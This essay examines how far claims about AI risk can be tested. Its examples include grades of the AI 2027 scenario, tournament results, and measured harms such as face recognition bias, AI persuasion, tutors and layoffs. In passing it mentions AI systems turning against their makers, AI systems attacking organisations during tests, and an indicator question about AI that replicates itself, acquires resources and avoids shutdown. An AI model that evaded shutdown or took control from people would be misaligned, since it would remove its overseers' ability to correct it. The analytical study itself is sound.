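Judgements made afterwards about whose forecasts were right are weaker evidence. Supporters of both Yudkowsky and Hanson can find passages from 2008 that fit what happened later. Another commenter observed that explaining why your side was "less surprised" by events is not much harder than defending its views in the first place.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

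Kokotajlo and his co-authors came much closer to meeting Jotto's conditions with *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025. It gives dates, test scores and sums of money for many of the steps on the way to superintelligence. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors, follows 53 of its predictions. This is how they stood after a year:

| Status | Number of predictions |
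|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows total 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%. One summary of the tracker repeats this figure but adds that over half of the predictions were still emerging or untestable. The two statements can't both be true, because each prediction has only one status. Only 22 predictions, or 42%, were emerging or untestable.

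The 51% figure overstates the scenario's accuracy so far because it includes predictions that are on track but haven't come true yet. Only about a quarter of the predictions are marked "confirmed".

The tracker also has no status for a prediction that turned out false. According to the scenario, the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. A strict grader would mark this forecast false, but the tracker's author describes it as running behind. If a forecast can't be marked false after its date passes, it starts to work like a claim with no deadline.

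Predictions about security did better than those about ability. In the scenario, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws on its own. This is better evidence for the safety community than a high test score, because the ability is dangerous and the community expected it. But people can still direct this ability, and it doesn't show that AI systems will have aims of their own.

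Kokotajlo's group has also graded the scenario, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75%, but the group chose the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result. It also admits that some of its successes were easy, such as describing training methods that companies already used.

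By mid-2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. It had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by then, but saw no sign that this had happened.

Outside forecasters at FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 scenario's models before publication and found the story far-fetched, but a year later they wrote that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the forecasts for mid-2025 were about a month behind schedule, though it called them the easiest to verify.

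There are two reasons for caution about all these grades. First, the predictions aren't independent, because continued rapid improvement in AI would make many of them come true together. Fifty-three correct predictions from a single scenario are therefore much less impressive than 53 on unrelated subjects. Second, the part of the scenario in which AI systems turn against their makers begins in the second half of 2027, so nothing that has happened so far could have confirmed or refuted it.

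Grading a forecast by the speed of progress can also turn a missed prediction into a delay. At 65% of the predicted speed, the rapid climb to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. To guard against endless postponement, Kokotajlo's group now publishes probabilities for particular dates. One member gives an 80% chance that by January 2035 a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If that hasn't happened by then, it will count against the forecast. The group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would leave the forecast untested.

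### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

To find out whether people who forecast the near future accurately also forecast the distant future accurately, researchers need both kinds of forecast from the same people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, observes that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best attempt so far. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. A smaller collaboration between sceptical and worried forecasters followed in 2023.

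By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The organisers give the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The table covers four AI benchmarks and shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
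| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. This supports Matthews, because the people who knew the field came closer than people with excellent general forecasting records. It supports the AI safety community less directly, since domain experts don't necessarily worry about extinction.

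The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, in which case some of their success with AI was luck.

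Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### Why predicting no change worked so well

Individual forecasters, however, did worse than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

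This can happen even when the forecasters are excellent. Imagine a tournament with 30 questions about unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening within three years. The no-change rule gives every disaster a probability of zero, while a perfect forecaster gives each one 1%. There is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that none happens, in which case the rule beats the perfect forecaster because zero was closer to the truth every time. Someone who gave each disaster 5% would then finish behind both.

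Real forecasters also make errors in both directions, which the no-change rule avoids by never predicting a change. Combining many people's forecasts cancels out some of these errors. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extrapolating trends.

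The success of the no-change rule gives no reassurance about rare events. A forecaster using it would predict no catastrophe every year, including the year one happened, and would have a perfect record on catastrophes until then. The same forecaster would have predicted that AI test scores would stay at their 2022 level, which was badly wrong. Assuming little change can work well on average and still miss the few changes that matter most. As with Hubinger's estimate, a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about whose probability of extinction is right.

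### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The tournament's organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with the same person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute says short-term accuracy gives "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates to believe.

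This result counts against concluding that people are right about extinction just because they forecast well. It equally undermines the argument that superforecasters' low estimates must be right because superforecasters have good records. But it is far from proving that the two kinds of judgement are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they don't isolate the people who understood AI best.

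Comparing the two groups on AI alone is more favourable to the worried side. In the tournament's original forecasts, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts, who had been less surprised by AI progress, thus gave a median estimate about eight times as high. But these are only two groups, they differed in many other ways, and even the experts' figure is far below Yudkowsky's.

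More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

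## Whether claims about ongoing harm can turn out false

The tournament's organisers will be able to settle their question about Bostrom in 2030 because they fixed its wording and deadline in advance. Researchers can also word claims about ongoing harms so that evidence could show them to be false. The claim "AI harms learning" can't turn out false, since some student somewhere has surely learned less because of a chatbot. Researchers could instead test whether students who are given an AI tutor score lower than similar students who aren't.

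A testable claim about harm needs a population, a comparison and a size. The population tells researchers whom to study, and the comparison separates AI's effect from what would have happened anyway. Without a size, an effect too small to matter would still make the claim true. Here are six common complaints about AI, reworded so that evidence could count against them:

| Open-ended wording | Measurable wording | Result so far |
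|---|---|---|
| AI manipulates voters with personal messages. | Messages that a model tailors to each reader persuade more than messages it writes for everyone. | Failed in a large experiment |
| AI deceives voters. | AI content made up at least 10% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers found on Meta's platforms in 2024. | Failed |
| Face recognition is biased. | Leading systems falsely match West Africans at least twice as often as Eastern Europeans. | Held |
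| AI harms learning. | Students with an AI tutor get lower marks than similar students without one. | Split |
| AI destroys jobs. | American unemployment is at least one percentage point higher than it would be without AI. | Unlikely, but hard to measure |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms. | People who read about extinction rate present harms as less serious. | Not supported; budgets and laws untested |

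### Political messages and elections

Political microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a particular voter based on personal data. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for imagining that such methods would turn people into puppets of technology companies. According to the essay, research has found that microtargeted ads have modest effects, if any, and critics like Zuboff are too trusting of claims made by the people selling them.

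Language models renewed the fear of political microtargeting because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave GPT-4 a participant's demographic and political details and had it write that person a message on one of four issues. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages raised support for the position by 4.83 percentage points on average, while messages GPT-4 wrote without any personal details raised it by 6.20 points. This difference is the opposite of what the claim predicts and could easily have arisen by chance.

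Both kinds of message worked, so this result counts against microtargeting but not against the idea that AI can persuade people. Later experiments give stronger evidence that it can. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Personalisation again made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also made the models less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

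Those are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do that. Anyone who warned about microtargeting in 2018 and now cites these results is making a different claim. The new claim may well be more important, but it doesn't make the old one correct.

Many people also predicted that fake pictures, voices and videos would disrupt the elections of 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national votes. According to the Knight Institute's essay, it was premature to project that synthetic content would single-handedly destroy democratic institutions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number,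 and its fact-checkers may have missed good fakes, but they would have had to miss a great many for the true share to reach 10%.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined individual cases and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

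None of this could refute the claim that AI deceives voters. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video news report circulated in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. Some people probably believed it, so the video confirms this open-ended claim. But Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so it doesn't support the claim that such fakes decide elections.

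### Error rates in face recognition

The claim that face recognition makes more mistakes on some groups than others has held up through many attempts to measure it. The most famous test, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined a related technology, programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They ran 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three European countries through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

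The companies could have disproved this by rerunning the test, but they changed their products instead. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for this group.

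This suggests that naming a company makes it improve, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so those two may have been improving too, from a worse starting point.

The best evidence on face recognition software comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each program scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. NIST sets the threshold so that a program wrongly matches about 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people, then calculates this error rate separately by age, sex and region of birth. Both people in a pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than comparing strangers at random.

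The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises results for the ten best programs as of March 2025. On average, they produced false matches about 23 times as often for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as often for women as for men, and 2.9 times as often for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The groups differed much less in missed matches, where a program fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that "face recognition works worse for Black people" for false matches, but only weakly supports it for missed matches.

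The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Photographs from different countries may differ in lighting and cameras, and wrong names on visa photographs can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the report's authors that in practice the gap between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. The claim in the table requires a factor of two, so it would be false if that figure were right for the ten best programs. NIST's measurements use more than a billion pairs of photographs, and other laboratories' results broadly support them, so I would need a documented test to prefer the 1.5 figure.

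The harm from a 23-fold gap depends on how common false matches are. If a program wrongly matched one person in a billion from one group and 23 in a billion from another, hardly anyone would be harmed. The best programs are now very accurate under good conditions, but police often search with images of blurred or partly hidden faces, where errors are far more common. The Federation of American Scientists also cites some evidence that the gap between groups widens as the task gets harder.

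British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. A press report stored in the AI Incident Database gives the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower setting of the software as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce false matches in fewer than one search for white people and 55 for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

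Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. The police had known about the bias for more than a year. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It also says that trained staff check every possible match, so a false match needn't lead to an arrest.

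In 2023, the same laboratory had tested a different program, which London's Metropolitan Police use on live video. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at the force's own settings. A strict setting produces few false matches, so a test may have too few to reveal a difference, and ID Tech Wire went too far in concluding that bias had been eliminated. Still, the result shows that a claim of bias can fail for one program at one setting while it holds for another.

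A gap in error rates also doesn't show how many people a system has hurt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared, partly because researchers warned early and companies and governments responded. The essay offers no figures for this claim, though it is plausible given what happened after *Gender Shades*. If the response did prevent harm, it also made it hard to judge whether the original warning was accurate, as the Y2K repairs did.

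### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help or harm students, and they point in different directions.

Google DeepMind reported the most encouraging result in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google was assessing its own product, but it could still have found no effect.

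In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, and seldom used the tutor. The trial is therefore evidence that offering a tutor does little when students seldom use it, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of heavy use.

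In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues report a trial across 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

The claim that AI tutors lower students' marks is false for the classes in Sierra Leone, unsupported in Tennessee and true at the university. The trials differ in the students' ages, the software, the teacher's role and the outcome, so we can't tell which difference mattered. One possible explanation comes from an earlier experiment, in which Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students either an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with no AI,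 but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students with the hint version largely avoided this loss.

A critic could still find harm in the Sierra Leone results, because stronger students gained most and the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. This concern is reasonable and the trial can test it, but it differs from the claim about lower marks.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

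Job losses are easy to count, but it is hard to establish which ones AI caused. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If at least one of those companies was telling the truth, the open-ended claim that AI has caused some job losses is true.

The 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI over 42 months average about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges American employers have made each month in recent years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. If AI had added a percentage point, the rate without it would have been 3.0%, which the United States last had in 1953. A very large effect on unemployment therefore looks unlikely, although some people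 who lose their jobs stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed.

These numbers are compatible with smaller effects. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November and hiring had stalled, but interest rates, weak demand and other factors can also cause a stall. Heavy losses in a few occupations can also be missed in a national average. Goldman itself sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

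The count of layoffs could be wrong in either direction. An executive who hired too many people may tell investors that the company is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient. Another may replace departing staff with software and never announce a layoff, or may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger customers. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from those jobs wouldn't give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff count is a total of announcements over three and a half years and the construction estimate is a comparison with a trend. The construction jobs also don't do much to help people dismissed from other kinds of work, such as graphic design.

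Researchers can better judge whether AI is causing a harm by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) did this with payroll records. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that hit whole companies. If young workers had done equally well in both kinds of occupation, that would have been evidence against the claim that AI was reducing their employment. The finding supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because exposed occupations such as programming may have been shrinking for other reasons.

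### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is itself a claim about a diffuse harm. In its open-ended form it is almost certainly true, because at least one journalist must have spent a day writing about extinction that they would otherwise have spent writing about biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi ran a fair test of a measurable version of the claim, that headlines about extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. They found no consistent drop. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers repeated the measurement in the third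 experiment, the increase was 0.12 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

These experiments measured how people respond to five headlines, not to years of coverage. Readers could also rate both dangers highly, so the ratings don't show whether the two compete for limited time in a parliament. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. News coverage is a little easier to check. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting in 27 countries and found that existential risk was a small part of it, well behind present and tangible risks.

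*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes a more specific accusation about lawmaking. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes when AI executives began to warn about the end of civilisation. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, in Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

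This version names people, a law and dates, so it can be wrong. But the order of events doesn't show that one caused the next. Companies also lobbied against the Act over cost and competition, which could have weakened it without any talk of extinction. Minutes, drafts and interviews with negotiators might show which arguments changed which clauses. If negotiators kept clauses on discrimination but cut rules for the most powerful models, that would count against Kayser-Bril's explanation.

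The philosophers and policy researchers behind *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* broke the distraction argument into parts. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

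For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. The argument holds only if all three answers are yes. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who played down the risks of their products. As for lawmakers, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

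The researchers conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. A laboratory might have to choose between removing prejudice from its training data and working on more distant dangers. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and their evidence on lawmaking consists of a few prominent American examples. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit fits the critics' account better, since it emphasised existential risk. The researchers reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

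Funding is the biggest gap in the evidence. In August 2023, after extinction had become front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $1.33 million, up from $570,000 in 2021. The increase rules out a collapse in support for this one group, but it doesn't show whether the grant would have been larger if nobody had been talking about extinction, which is what the distraction argument is about.

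### What incident databases can count

Advocates often support claims of growing harm with counts from sources such as the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. One well-documented entry proves that a kind of harm exists. But the number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often somebody notices and reports it.

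Suppose people use a system a million times in one year, it harms someone once in every 10,000 uses, and a tenth of the cases reach the database. That makes 100 harms and 10 entries. The next year people use it four million times, the rate of harm halves to 1 in 20,000, and journalists find a fifth of the cases. That makes 200 harms and 40 new entries. Someone who saw only that yearly entries had quadrupled couldn't tell that the number of victims had doubled or that the rate of harm had halved. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents would catch more cases, but calculating the rate would still require a count of uses.

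Wrongful arrests raise the same difficulty. By March 2026, face recognition had led police to the wrong person in at least nine documented cases in the United States. Nine is a minimum, because some victims never learn that software picked them out, and others plead guilty or can't afford to investigate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it. These two figures don't give an error rate, because the nine cases come from the whole country and a different period. Finding the rate would require drawing a random sample of such arrests and establishing how many of the people were innocent.

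## What can count for or against a catastrophe claim before the catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't take a random sample of catastrophes as they can of arrests, which police make in the thousands. People have to judge the danger from other evidence. Sceptics point to the years that have passed without a catastrophe, while people who fear one point to smaller events, such as AI systems attacking real organisations during tests.

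### How much a quiet year proves

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al.) reports that by the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

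Suppose each group spreads its risk evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. On the worried view, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the first four years is 0.8^(4/77), or about 98.8%. On the sceptical view, it is above 99.99%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.012 in the sceptics' favour, so after four years without a catastrophe, someone who began evenly split between the two views should be about 50.3% confident in the sceptical one. Even if humanity reached 2100 unharmed, that person's confidence would rise to only about 55.5%, because the worried view also gave that outcome an 80% chance.

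Bolder forecasts lose credibility faster when no catastrophe happens. Someone who gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years leaves only a 10% chance of avoiding one. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptics by about 10 to 1 and raise the undecided person's confidence in them from 50% to 91%.

Most people who fear a catastrophe expect the risk to rise as AI becomes more capable, which makes early quiet years even weaker evidence. Suppose the total risk by 2100 is still 20%, but the yearly risk is ten times as high after 2040 as before. The chance of a catastrophe in the first four years is then about 1 in 700. Four quiet years would move the undecided person to about 50.04%, a shift roughly an eighth as large as the original.

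This argument is sound, but a forecaster can easily abuse it by repeatedly moving the dangerous period further into the future. Tying the risk to a level of AI ability would make that harder. Both groups in the 2023 study thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% and 90%). A forecaster who thinks the danger begins when AI reaches that level could say now how many years without a catastrophe after that point would count as a serious failure of the forecast.

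### Why survivors' records mislead

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives extinction a 10% chance in the next decade. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, about 900 survive the decade, and nobody is left to keep records in the rest. Survivors therefore only ever see a 10% forecast followed by no extinction, so even a perfectly accurate forecaster looks to them like someone who exaggerated the risk.

Surviving a decade without extinction is some evidence for a lower risk of extinction. Some people conclude that it is no evidence at all, because survivors could never have observed anything else. But a patient who doesn't know whether an operation is safe or kills one patient in six under anaesthetic could never have observed the fatal outcome either, and waking up still favours the safe operation by 6 to 5.

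Survivors could score forecasts of disasters that fall short of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% from the worried group and 1% from the sceptics. The study's main question is much harder to score. Besides extinction, it counts a collapse in which the population stays below one million for at least a million years, which nobody in 2100 could confirm.

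### Warnings that prevent the disaster

A sound warning can also look false because people acted on it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study accused the worried group of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" that would have little to do with reality, and gave Y2K as an example. Defenders of the Y2K warnings point to the repairs, which began over a decade before the public took notice. A centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia worked together to stop computer errors from triggering a nuclear launch.

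If the Y2K repairs worked, a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 was nearly certain whether the original fault was deadly or trivial. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the quiet day can't settle how serious the fault was. Better evidence would come from similar systems that nobody repaired.

AI companies create the same difficulty when they respond to a warning by adding safeguards. Testers can avoid this by switching the safeguards off and watching what the model does, but they are then testing a system that customers never use. Forecasters can help by estimating the chance of catastrophe both if nobody acts and if governments and companies take particular precautions.

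The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and six of its eleven members lowered their forecasts. Three of the six gave the response from policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research had come to seem more likely, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean this person thought unregulated AI was any safer than before.

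Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can credit the precautions. For this explanation to be credible, the forecaster would have to name the precaution and give some evidence of what it prevented. A Y2K engineer could do this by testing the unrepaired software. Someone who says public concern prevented an AI catastrophe would find it much harder.

### The charge of crying wolf

At a conference in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the warnings. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

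Guo's historical examples are weak parallels for AI catastrophe claims. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury electric cables after a series of fatal accidents. These were fears of local harm, and some were justified. The Large Hadron Collider is a closer parallel. In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the particle accelerator because he feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists examined that danger and agreed that there was nothing to worry about, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

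Roose's point is harder to dismiss, but defenders of AI safety reply that few credible people have made dated predictions of an AI catastrophe that failed. One of them publicly asked for examples and received none that qualified. Some replies cited proposals to regulate models above a low threshold of computing power, but those are policies, not predictions. Others cited OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. The strongest example came from a small protest group. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom critics often accuse of crying wolf, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, and that prediction can't fail until 2043.

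The search was informal, and the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. Its result is plausible, but a lack of failed predictions shows good judgement only if the community made enough predictions that could have failed. People who rarely give dates make few such predictions. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast did fail, though it was about extinction from nanotechnology.

Critics often treat a warning of a possible disaster as a prediction that it will happen. If ten people each correctly warn that a separate, independent disaster has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten occurs (0.9^10). The defender who asked for examples also said that critics could fairly accuse the community of having cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, roughly by the start of 2035.

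### Looking for events that would change minds

An *early indicator* is an event that people could observe before a catastrophe and that should change how likely they think the catastrophe is. The 2023 study was an attempt to find some. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, recruited partly on the advice of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy.

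The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. This suggests that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

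The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for early indicators and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the *value of information*, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from finding out whether the event happens.

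Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to the original one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Nobody can expect to become more worried on average without being inconsistent, because anyone who expects that should already be more worried.

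To calculate the value of information, let *p* be the current estimate and *q* the estimate after learning the answer. The amount learned is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of *D* over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of about 0.562, so the indicator's value is about 5% of that. For at least half of the worried participants, the best question in the study was about as informative as this indicator or more so.

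An event that would greatly change a forecast can still have a low value of information if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But the same group gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether the disasters happened. Someone at 0.1% also can't consistently expect a big increase, because a more than 10% chance of later moving above 1% would already put their present estimate above 0.1%.

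The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they needn't average out as the numbers in the example do.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried / sceptics | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' estimate: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
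| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
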